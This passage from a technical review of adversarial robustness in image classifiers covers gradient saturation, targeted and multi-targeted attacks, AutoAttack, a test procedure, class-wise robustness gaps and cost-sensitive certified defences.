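Xuan and colleagues say that the resistance doesn't extend to targeted attacks. They argue this from the gradient formula, since a targeted attack doesn't need to move towards all the wrong classes at once. They don't measure it directly. The closest evidence is the last column, which covers Carlini and Wagner's attack, because that attack normally follows the margin between the true class and one wrong class.

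### Balance or saturation

They attribute the PGD result to training at a high temperature, which spreads the learning signal over all the wrong classes and leaves an image about equally far from each of them. The untargeted gradient then pulls towards all nine wrong classes at once rather than towards one. They add that the gradient is also weak.

Saturation from very large logits explains the same result more simply. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network gives an image 99% confidence at its training temperature, with the rest shared equally among the wrong classes. The true class's logit must exceed each of the others by τ · ln(891), or about 6.8τ. At τ = 100 the gap is 679, so when an attack runs the network at τ = 1, each wrong class has a probability of about 10^−295. Single-precision arithmetic can't represent positive numbers below about 10^−45, so the computed gradient is exactly zero.

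The same calculation gives wrong-class probabilities of roughly 10^−30 for training at τ = 10, which the computer can still represent, and 10^−89 at τ = 30, which it can't. PGD accuracy jumps between those two temperatures. The 99% is an assumption, and confidence varies between images, but the jump is about where saturation should cause one. Attacking these networks at τ = 1 weakens the gradients, although Xuan and colleagues believed it prevented this.

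In the two-pixel cat example, multiplying the logits by 100 gives 600 for cat, 300 for dog and 0 for truck. The attacker can change each pixel by up to 1 in a single step from the original image.

| Attack | Computed direction | Change | New logits (cat, dog, truck) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | (0, 0) | none | 600, 300, 0 | cat |
| Targeted at dog | (−100, 500) | (−1, +1) | 400, 700, −100 | dog |
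| Targeted at truck | (200, 300) | (+1, +1) | 400, 500, 300 | dog |

Both targeted attacks change the model's answer, even the one that misses its target. The untargeted attack would also work if the attacker first divided the logits by 100.

Balance between the wrong classes is less plausible at this scale. If one wrong logit is 7 above another, its class gets about 1,100 times the weight in the gradient, and 7 is only 1% of a lead of 679. Xuan and colleagues support their explanation by showing that images lie at similar distances from all the wrong classes, but they first rescaled every model's distances to a common range. Their result therefore shows that the distances are similar relative to each model's own scale, whereas the softmax depends on absolute differences. Even if the wrong classes were exactly tied, a random start could put one slightly ahead and give it most of the gradient.

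A mixed direction is a more realistic problem when the logits are small. If the toy logits were 0.6, 0.3 and 0, dog would get only 1.35 times truck's weight. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises this to 20 times. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) did this inside PGD to attack a defence that weights training images by their distance from a class boundary, and showed that the defence was less robust than it had appeared. The paper credits a stronger gradient, but PGD usually keeps only the gradient's sign, so the less mixed direction may have mattered more.

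Rescaling the logits and running the untargeted attack again can separate the two explanations. Accuracy should fall sharply if saturation is the cause, but not if the wrong classes really are balanced, because dividing all the logits by the same number doesn't favour any of them. Xuan and colleagues don't report this test, but *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* includes it for another CIFAR-10 defence, neural level sets. Untargeted PGD with cross-entropy left 79.12% accuracy, close to the clean 81.30%. With rescaled logits, the same attack left 40.12%, almost the same as with the margin loss (40.07%).

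That attack divides the logits by the difference between the two largest, then multiplies them by a factor chosen at each step to keep rounding errors small relative to the gradient. For the toy cat the factor is about 1.1, which gives probabilities of roughly 70%, 22% and 7% whether the raw logits are 6, 3 and 0 or a hundred times larger. Saturation alone can therefore produce a 39-point difference between two untargeted attacks.

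Balance may still contribute to Xuan's result. Neither explanation is a reason to call the model robust, since both explain why PGD fails to find images that another attack found within the same budget. The same doubt applies to Xuan's models that combine temperature with adversarial training. Their accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 42.63% at τ = 1 to 49.16% at τ = 70, but the paper reports no other attack on them.

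Changing the loss or adding a target doesn't overcome every kind of gradient masking. Logit squeezing, proposed alongside logit pairing, penalises large logits, so saturation is an unlikely cause of its apparent robustness. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) found that it creates many local peaks in the loss surface, where PGD gets stuck. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, accuracy was 27.0% under ordinary ten-step PGD, but fell to 7.0% with 400 larger steps and to 1.7% with 100 random restarts. All these attacks were untargeted. A tester therefore has to vary the starting point and step size as well as the loss.

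### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Croce and Hein designed a loss that large logits can't saturate. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides the margin by another difference between logits:

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − the largest wrong logit) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. The toy cat has a DLR of −(6 − 3)/(6 − 0) = −0.5, and still has −0.5 after a hundredfold increase in its logits. The loss becomes positive once a wrong class takes the lead. The version for a target class t is

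Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

The denominator has to change because otherwise, when the target class ranked third, the ratio would be exactly −1 whatever the attacker did, and the gradient would be zero.

Croce and Hein's tests of published defences show how much damage comes from the loss and how much from the targets. The table gives accuracy for five CIFAR-10 models. Two of them come from defences published in 2020, one by Pang and colleagues and one by Kim and Wang.

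| Model | Clean | Untargeted cross-entropy | Untargeted DLR | DLR with nine targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues' defence | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.49% | 0.00% |
| Neural level sets | 81.30% | 79.67% | 44.50% | 41.16% |
| Bilateral Adversarial Training | 92.80% | 59.09% | 40.33% | 33.61% |
| Kim and Wang's defence | 91.51% | 56.64% | 48.41% | 35.93% |
| Standard adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.75% | 46.03% | 44.28% |

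For the first two models, changing the loss caused nearly all of the drop in accuracy, and an untargeted attack was enough once it had a usable gradient. Kim and Wang's defence lost 12 points from adding targets and 8 from changing the loss. Standard adversarial training hardly changed. The split between the two effects is approximate because the untargeted DLR attack had five random restarts and the targeted one had nine runs.

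The third row covers Wang and Zhang's model, which they trained on images pushed towards the most confusing class. Their own tests gave it 58.6% accuracy, but attacks aimed at each of the nine wrong classes reduced this to 33.61%, and the full set of attacks in AutoAttack reduced it to 29.35%. Much of the defence's apparent success against untargeted attacks was due to gradient masking.

Across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted DLR attack was stronger than the untargeted version in 35 of 36 comparisons. The targeted version of FAB, an attack that looks for the nearest class boundary, was stronger in 29 of 32. Most of the gaps were a few points. On MNIST, however, the untargeted DLR attack was stronger on six of nine models.

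### Attacking every wrong class

Saturation can't explain Qin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, because their untargeted attack already used a difference between logits. At each step it moved towards the wrong class with the highest logit, and that class could change during the attack. Their multi-targeted attack instead ran a separate search for each wrong class. The table includes the two networks compared earlier and adds one trained with TRADES and one trained with a curvature penalty, all with the same architecture.

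| Training method | Untargeted attack | Every wrong class targeted | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 55.26% | 49.79% | 5.47 points |
| Linearity penalty | 54.95% | 52.81% | 2.14 points |
| TRADES | 51.65% | 50.53% | 1.12 points |
| Curvature penalty | 47.69% | 45.51% | 2.18 points |

Standard adversarial training drops from first place to third. It lost a similar 5.17 points when Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison on a smaller network. The gradient is usable here, but an attack that always follows the leading class can still get stuck, as in the earlier one-dimensional example.

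Targeting every class also means more searches, which could explain some of the drop but not all of it. Gowal and colleagues gave the ordinary and multi-targeted attacks the same total number of gradient steps, and the multi-targeted attack was stronger on all four CIFAR-10 models they tested. Adding restarts to ordinary PGD soon stopped helping, and one run per target was more effective than hundreds of untargeted restarts.

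Gowal and colleagues also ran both attacks on the two published ImageNet networks that Xie's group had trained on random targets. The denoising network looked more robust than the plain one under ordinary PGD, but the two were equally robust under the multi-targeted attack. Xie's group had found the denoising network more robust to random-target attacks. Gowal and colleagues infer from this that it has fewer confusing classes, which could explain why ordinary PGD missed more adversarial examples on it. A network that resists random-target attacks better can therefore also look more robust to untargeted attacks than it is.

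On MNIST the ordinary attack was slightly stronger, leaving 88.21% accuracy compared with 88.43% for the attack that varies its targets. The MNIST model behaves much less linearly around each image, so varying the starting point helps more than varying the target. Evaluators should run both attacks, because which one is stronger depends on the model.

### AutoAttack and its nine targets

AutoAttack's four parts differ greatly in how much computation they need. The first two use APGD, a form of PGD that, when progress stalls, halves its step size and returns to the best image found so far. The numbers of forward and backward passes through the network come from *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024).

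| Part | Goal | Search | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | any wrong class | one run of 100 steps | 200 |
| APGD with targeted DLR | nine target classes | 100 steps per target | 1,800 |
| FAB, targeted form | nine target classes | 100 steps per target | 2,727 |
| Square Attack | any wrong class | 5,000 queries | 5,000 |

These are upper limits, because once one attack in the collection succeeds on an image, the others don't need to run on it. Croce and Hein tried the collection on 49 models without tuning it, and for 13 of them it found an accuracy more than 10 points below the published figure.

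Square Attack, which uses no gradients, can be decisive even though it looks inefficient next to the other attacks. On one CIFAR-10 defence, it cut accuracy to 20.44%, while targeted DLR cut it to 32.34% and FAB left it at the clean 79.28%. When an attack without gradients beats attacks with full access to them, the defence's gradients are almost certainly misleading.

On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, nine targets cover only a small share of the wrong classes. AutoAttack takes those with the highest logits, but a high logit doesn't guarantee a nearby boundary. Melamed and colleagues rank the candidates by

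(z_y − z_t) / ‖∇z_t − ∇z_y‖

The numerator is the logit gap the target class has to close, and the denominator is how fast a change to the image can close it. A class with a much lower logit can therefore come first if its logit rises steeply as the image changes. In two of their ImageNet examples, the attack succeeded by targeting the classes ranked 18th and 52nd by logit, on images that AutoAttack had failed to break.

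One attack, which used only APGD, scored the 100 classes with the highest logits and targeted the nine that scored best. Across nine adversarially trained models, it broke every image that AutoAttack broke and lowered accuracy by a further 0 to 0.07 points. It ran about five times as fast as AutoAttack on ImageNet and 3.5 times as fast on CIFAR-100. AutoAttack's shortcut therefore makes very little difference to measured accuracy on models of this kind. This result doesn't justify dropping the gradient-free attack when testing a new defence, whose gradients may be less reliable.

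*Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) also saves time, by trying targets in order of probability and stopping at the first success. This works for measuring robust accuracy, because one successful attack is enough to count an input as not robust. Measuring a target success rate still requires trying the remaining targets.

### Mixing losses and choosing targets during an attack

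If an untargeted attack fails partly because of its loss, a better sequence of losses might make separate targets unnecessary. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) switched between losses within one run. Compared with a single loss, combining cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.05 points, and combining cross-entropy with DLR lowered it by 1.39.

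*Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) uses cross-entropy only to choose the initial direction, and DLR for the rest of the attack. The best version of the attack also moves away from the class ranked tenth for the first few steps, until the ranking settles. The table gives results for one robust CIFAR-10 network.

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Time |
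|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 seconds |
| Untargeted, DLR | 68.23% | 276 seconds |
| Untargeted, best hybrid | 67.44% | 275 seconds |
| Targeted DLR | 67.29% | 1,938 seconds |

The hybrid gets within 0.15 points of the targeted attack in about a seventh of the time. Across all twelve models tested, the remaining gap was between 0.01 and 0.70 points. Reversing the order of the losses worked worse. All twelve models were already known to be robust, so the hybrid is a good, fast test for that kind of model, but it may not expose a new form of masking.

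Black-box attacks have a similar problem. SimBA, for example, tries one small pattern at a time and keeps it if the true class becomes less likely, no matter which wrong class gains. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) lets such an attack run untargeted for a few steps, then fixes the leading wrong class as its target. On an undefended ImageNet network, this raised the success rate of SimBA from 43% to 70% and that of Square Attack with cross-entropy loss from 81% to 94%. With a random target, the rates fell to 14% and 53% respectively, so the benefit depends on picking a class that is within reach.

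Choosing a target did not improve Square Attack with its usual margin loss, which already pushes towards the highest-scoring wrong class. It also made no significant difference on two adversarially trained networks. On most images, the attack either succeeded within 100 steps or failed for the whole search, so a better search direction could have helped on only a few. Each of these networks was tested on only 50 images, too few to rule out an effect of a few percentage points, which is about what choosing a target adds to gradient-based attacks.

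### A test procedure

These results suggest the following procedure for a defence that is supposed to stop untargeted attacks, with targeted success recorded alongside.

1. Fix the budget and the set of images, and measure clean accuracy. An image that the model misclassifies without an attack already counts as a failure.
2. Run untargeted PGD with cross-entropy, using several step sizes and random starts. Check how much of the gradient is exactly zero, and repeat the attack with the logits divided and multiplied by 10 and 100.
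3. Run an untargeted attack with the margin loss or DLR.
4. Attack every wrong class separately if there are about ten. With hundreds of classes, attack at least nine, ranked by logit gap divided by gradient size.
5. Run a gradient-free attack, and try images made on a similar undefended model.
6. Adapt each attack to the defence. If it includes a detector, an attack succeeds only if the classifier is wrong and the detector accepts the image. If it is random, average the gradient over many draws.
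7. Double the number of steps. If accuracy falls noticeably, the search wasn't finished.

When measuring robust accuracy, any attack that makes the model give a wrong answer counts as successful, even if it was a targeted attack that aimed for "truck" and got "dog". As Carlini and colleagues recommend, an image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack.

| Test | Images misclassified | Accuracy under this test | Accuracy under all tests so far |
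|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| Untargeted cross-entropy | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| Untargeted DLR | 1, 2, 3, 10 | 60% | 60% |
| Every wrong class targeted | 2, 3, 4, 5, 10 | 50% | 40% |
| Gradient-free attack | 1, 6, 10 | 70% | 30% |

The evaluator should report an accuracy of 30%, although no single attack reduced accuracy below 50%. Image 6 should be examined again, because only the gradient-free attack succeeded on it, and a better gradient attack might succeed on other images too.

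The target success rate must be counted separately. With ten classes, each of the ten images has nine wrong classes, which gives 90 pairs of an image and a target class. If the model outputs the target class for 12 of these pairs, an attacker who picks a target at random succeeds 13.3% of the time. This rate should be reported in addition to the 30%.

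## When the choice of target class matters

An average over all target classes, such as the 13.3% in the last example, does not reflect differences in how easy each wrong answer is to produce or how much harm it does. Some class pairs are much harder to attack than others, and a car that reads a stop sign as "speed limit 80" is in more danger than one that reads it as "give way". Robust accuracy also gives every error the same weight, so the more dangerous of two models can score higher.

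### Two models and a stop sign

Suppose an attacker alters stop signs, and a model can misread them only as "give way", with a harm of 1, or "speed limit 80", with a harm of 20. Two models differ in how they resist the attacker.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate when aiming for "give way" | 40% | 10% |
| Success rate when aiming for "speed limit 80" | 1% | 10% |
| Success rate when any wrong answer counts | 40% to 41% | 10% to 20% |
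| Average harm when aiming for "give way" | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average harm when aiming for "speed limit 80" | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The untargeted rates are ranges because the two attacks may succeed on the same signs or on different ones. Model B has higher robust accuracy, at least 80% compared with at most 60% for Model A. But an attacker who aims for the most harmful answer causes ten times as much harm with B as with A. B is still worse if the attacker can choose the more harmful reachable answer for each sign, with an average harm of at least 2.0 compared with at most 0.6 for A.

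### How much class pairs differ

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, measured the success of targeted attacks on four CIFAR-10 class pairs. Their attack takes an image from the source class and a random image from the target class. It uses PGD with a budget of 8/255 to alter the first image so that a reference network's internal features for it are as close as possible to those for the second. They then tested the altered image on a different network.

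| Network under attack | Reference network | Cat to dog | Dog to cat | Car to plane | Plane to car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 71.41% | 80.36% | 54.08% | 76.74% |
| Ordinary | Adversarially trained | 11.30% | 9.58% | 1.24% | 2.63% |
| Adversarially trained | Ordinary | 9.60% | 15.16% | 0.34% | 0.40% |

In their text, Li and Li describe the last row as results for the ordinary network, but their table lists those rates under the adversarially trained one.

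The attack's success depends on its direction as well as on the pair of classes. On the ordinary network, it turned planes into cars 23 percentage points more often than cars into planes. Adversarial training made success rates far less equal across pairs, cutting the dog-to-cat rate to about a fifth of its original value and the plane-to-car rate to about one two-hundredth. The attack on the adversarially trained network was stronger when it used features from a reference network that was also adversarially trained, but the imbalance remained, with success rates of 26.00% for dog to cat and 1.96% for plane to car. An attacker with access to the network's own gradients would probably do better on every pair, so these rates are useful mainly for comparing pairs.

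Weaknesses in an attack can distort such comparisons, but formal verification avoids this problem. A verifier either proves that no change within a budget produces a given answer or finds one that does. In *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, Bosman, Münz and colleagues ran a verifier on images of the digit 9 for three small MNIST networks to find the largest safe budget against each of the other nine digits. The safe budgets differed significantly between most target digits. They also differed between networks for the same target, so a user worried about one particular error can't rely on overall robustness to choose the safest network.

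### Weak source classes and attractive target classes

A class can be weak in two ways. It is a vulnerable source if attackers can easily get its images misclassified as other classes, and an attractive target if they can easily get other images assigned to it.

Most recent work measures the first weakness. Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 20-step PGD and found 71.9% accuracy on ships but only 21.2% on cats. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, warned that an average across classes can give false reassurance because an attacker may be free to concentrate on the weakest class.

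Models are often less robust on some classes than on others. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) scored each class by how far the true class's probability exceeds that of the most probable wrong class. "Cat" was the weakest class in 76% of the 17 robust CIFAR-10 models they examined, and models with higher overall scores tended to have wider gaps between classes. Part of that trend is arithmetic, because a model with no robustness on any class has no gap.

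ImageNet results show the same effect. In *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) ran 40-step PGD with a budget of 0.03, or nearly 8/255. An ordinary network had an average error of 94.1%, with a standard deviation between classes of only 4.7 points. Adversarial training lowered the average error to 70.3% but raised the standard deviation to 15.8 points. Adding extra labels for the transformations used in training cut the average error to 32.7% and left the standard deviation at 15.3 points. That average is suspiciously low, because it implies 67.3% accuracy at almost twice the budget at which the robust ImageNet models described earlier scored 40% to 54%. Amerehi and Healy tested the method only with PGD, and the extra outputs may be acting as decoys, as in Target Training.

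*Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis* (Medi, Grabinski and Keuper, 2024) measures a class's attraction as the share of all misclassified images that a model assigns to it. Under untargeted PGD at 8/255, the paper's robust CIFAR-10 models were least accurate on deer, but they misclassified more images as "cat" than as any other class. Targeted PGD at 2/255 also succeeded more often when aimed at "cat" than at "deer". Medi and colleagues suggest that cats vary so much in appearance that the region a model assigns to "cat" is close to those of most other classes.

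The targeted test was necessary because an untargeted attack finds only one wrong answer per image. In the two-pixel cat example, a budget of 2 is enough to produce either "dog" or "truck". An untargeted attack would normally stop at "dog", so counting its errors would make "truck" look unreachable.

Some training methods try to even out these differences. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes an earlier method, Balance Adversarial Training, as pursuing both source-class and target-class fairness. Zhi's method works on the source side by giving more weight in training to the classes with the highest loss under attack.

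Other methods train on targeted examples. *FAIR-TAT* (Medi, Jung and Keuper, 2024) does so to reduce the gaps between classes. *FERD* (2025) found that attacks on a student network trained to copy a robust teacher succeeded much more often with some target classes than with others. It therefore spreads the training targets evenly, so that the same easy class isn't targeted repeatedly. This may lower average robustness, as random targets did in Levi and Kontorovich's experiments with standard adversarial training.

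### A lower bound for each wrong class

A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget can cause a given error. One kind works on each wrong class t separately. It computes a number J_t that is guaranteed to be no larger than the true logit's smallest possible lead over t:

J_t ≤ the minimum of [ z_y(x + δ) − z_t(x + δ) ] over all changes δ within the budget

If J_t is positive, class t can never overtake the true class, so no targeted attack can make the model predict t. If J_t is positive for every wrong class, the model's answer can't change, so the image is safe from untargeted attacks too.

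The logits for the two-pixel cat are linear, so its exact minimum leads are easy to calculate. With a budget of r per pixel, they are 3 − 6r over "dog" and 6 − 5r over "truck".

| Budget per pixel | Minimum lead over "dog" | Minimum lead over "truck" | Errors ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 4.0 | both |
| 1 | −3.0 | 1.0 | "truck" only |
| 1.4 | −5.4 | −1.0 | neither |

At a budget of 1.4, no attack can produce "truck", because "dog" still scores higher. The certificate doesn't account for this because it compares "truck" only with "cat". It can therefore leave a safe image uncertified, but it can't certify an unsafe one.

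Deep networks need a further approximation because many are built from units that output the larger of their input and zero, and the kink at zero makes the exact minimum too hard to compute. Wong and Kolter's method first finds a lower and an upper limit for each unit's input. If the input could be negative or positive, the method allows the output to lie anywhere in a triangle that contains both straight pieces of the unit's response. This permits some outputs that the real network can't produce, so the calculated minimum may be too low but never too high.

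These certificates depend on target classes throughout, but they also rule out untargeted attacks when they cover every wrong class, because an untargeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts one of those classes. A trapdoor that protects a single label doesn't prevent an untargeted attack from causing the model to predict a different wrong label.

### Training with a cost matrix

Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, used these bounds to train networks against the errors that do the most harm. The designer fills in a cost matrix C, in which C_jt is the harm done when an attacker makes the model read an image of class j as class t. A zero means that the error doesn't matter. Training then minimises

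(average of L(x, y) over clean images) + α · Σ_j [ average over images of class j of log(1 + Σ_t C_jt · exp(−J_t)) ]

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second penalises small or negative bounds in proportion to their costs, and α sets the balance between them. If every cost is 1, the logarithm is the loss that Wong and Kolter use to train against all errors equally.

Suppose that for one stop sign, the bound is −1 against "give way" and +1 against "speed limit 80". With equal costs, the two terms inside the logarithm are 2.72 and 0.37, so training focuses mainly on "give way", the error that the certificate doesn't yet rule out. With costs of 1 and 20, the terms are 2.72 and 7.36, so training focuses more on widening the margin against "speed limit 80", although the certificate already rules that error out.

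Zhang and Evans first trained an MNIST network to resist all errors equally, with a budget of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The certificate couldn't rule out every error for 13.80% of test images, but the rate varied widely between pairs of true and target digits. It couldn't rule out "9" for only 0.26% of images of the digit 1, but couldn't rule out "4" for 10% of images of the digit 9. They then trained separate networks to resist particular sets of costly errors. The table gives the share of relevant images for which the certificate couldn't rule out a costly error, with a budget of 2/255 for CIFAR-10.

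| Dataset | Costly errors | Uniform training | Cost-sensitive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 read as 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| MNIST | any other digit read as 1 | 2.23% | 0.14% |
| MNIST | 8 read as any other digit | 22.28% | 5.75% |
| MNIST | even digit read as any other digit | 13.13% | 9.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | frog read as bird | 19.90% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | dog read as any other class | 57.20% | 28.90% |
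| CIFAR-10 | animal read as vehicle | 16.67% | 7.42% |
| CIFAR-10 | vehicle read as animal | 12.07% | 8.00% |

The improvement was usually largest when few pairs had a cost. The cost-sensitive networks also misclassified fewer clean CIFAR-10 images, between 24.80% and 31.55%, compared with 31.80% for uniform training. Both results make sense if protecting a pair uses some of a network's limited capacity.

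The rows for the digit 8, even digits and dogs cover every wrong answer, so for those source classes the certificate also protects against untargeted attacks. The other cost-sensitive networks in the table have no such guarantee. The objective ignores class pairs with zero cost, and Zhang and Evans' tables don't include the cost-sensitive networks' overall robustness. A network trained only to stop frogs from being classified as birds might be easier to push from "frog" to "cat" than the uniform network.

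The method also works when some errors cost more than others. To model a forger who alters the digits on cheques, Zhang and Evans made the cost of raising a digit equal to the square of the increase, so turning 1 into 9 costs 64 and turning 8 into 9 costs 1. Cost-sensitive training reduced the average cost per image from 2.245 to 0.947. This measure adds up the costs of all the errors that the certificate can't rule out, so it overstates the harm from an attacker who can cause only one error per image.

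### Certificates for larger networks

Zhang and Evans acknowledge that their method works only for small networks and simple attacks. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, use a technique that scales better. A smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and gives the most common answer. Let h_k be the probability that a noisy copy gets the answer k, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. For an image that the smoothed classifier gets right, no change smaller than this Euclidean distance can produce the wrong class t:

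r_t = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(h_y) − Φ⁻¹(h_t) ]

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier reads noisy copies of a stop sign as "stop" 80% of the time, "give way" 19% and "speed limit 80" 1%. The certified distance is 0.43 against "give way" and 0.79 against "speed limit 80". The ordinary untargeted certificate is 0.43, the smaller of the two, because it uses the most common wrong answer.

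In practice, the probabilities are estimated from a finite sample, so the certificate holds with high probability, not certainty. The same sample of noisy copies can be used for every target class, so covering all of them takes little extra computation. Xin and colleagues also train networks to increase the distances for serious errors. They report better certified protection against those errors than earlier methods gave, including on medical images, with little change in overall accuracy.

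### Uncertain costs and unlisted harms

The costs of different misclassifications are hard to specify, because ImageNet has 999,000 ordered pairs of classes and the harm from the same error can depend on the circumstances. Misreading a stop sign as "give way" may be harmless on an empty road but fatal at a busy junction. Zhang and Evans had to invent their costs because MNIST and CIFAR-10 have no obvious security use.

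Rough estimates of the harm from each error are often enough to choose between models. In the stop-sign example, an attacker who always aims for the same answer does less harm against model A whenever "speed limit 80" is more than four times as harmful as "give way". A designer who is confident of that doesn't need the exact ratio. Harm can also be estimated for groups of classes, for example by setting it to zero for any confusion between dog breeds.

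Harms the designer did not list are a more serious problem. A designer who worries about missed stop signs might penalise only errors on images of stop signs. Bosman and colleagues point to the opposite error, where a car reads a 130 km/h speed-limit sign as a stop sign. An attacker who wants a car to brake suddenly on a motorway would choose that error, and the designer's cost-sensitive training would have done nothing to prevent it. Protection against untargeted attacks covers every misclassification, including those the designer did not think of.

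A compromise is to penalise every misclassification, but the worst ones much more heavily. Zhang and Evans tried this for the four vehicle classes in CIFAR-10, setting the penalty for mistaking a vehicle for an animal at ten times the penalty for mistaking it for another vehicle. The average penalty fell by 26%, from 4.183 to 3.095, whereas protecting frogs only from being mistaken for birds had cut that error by 94%.
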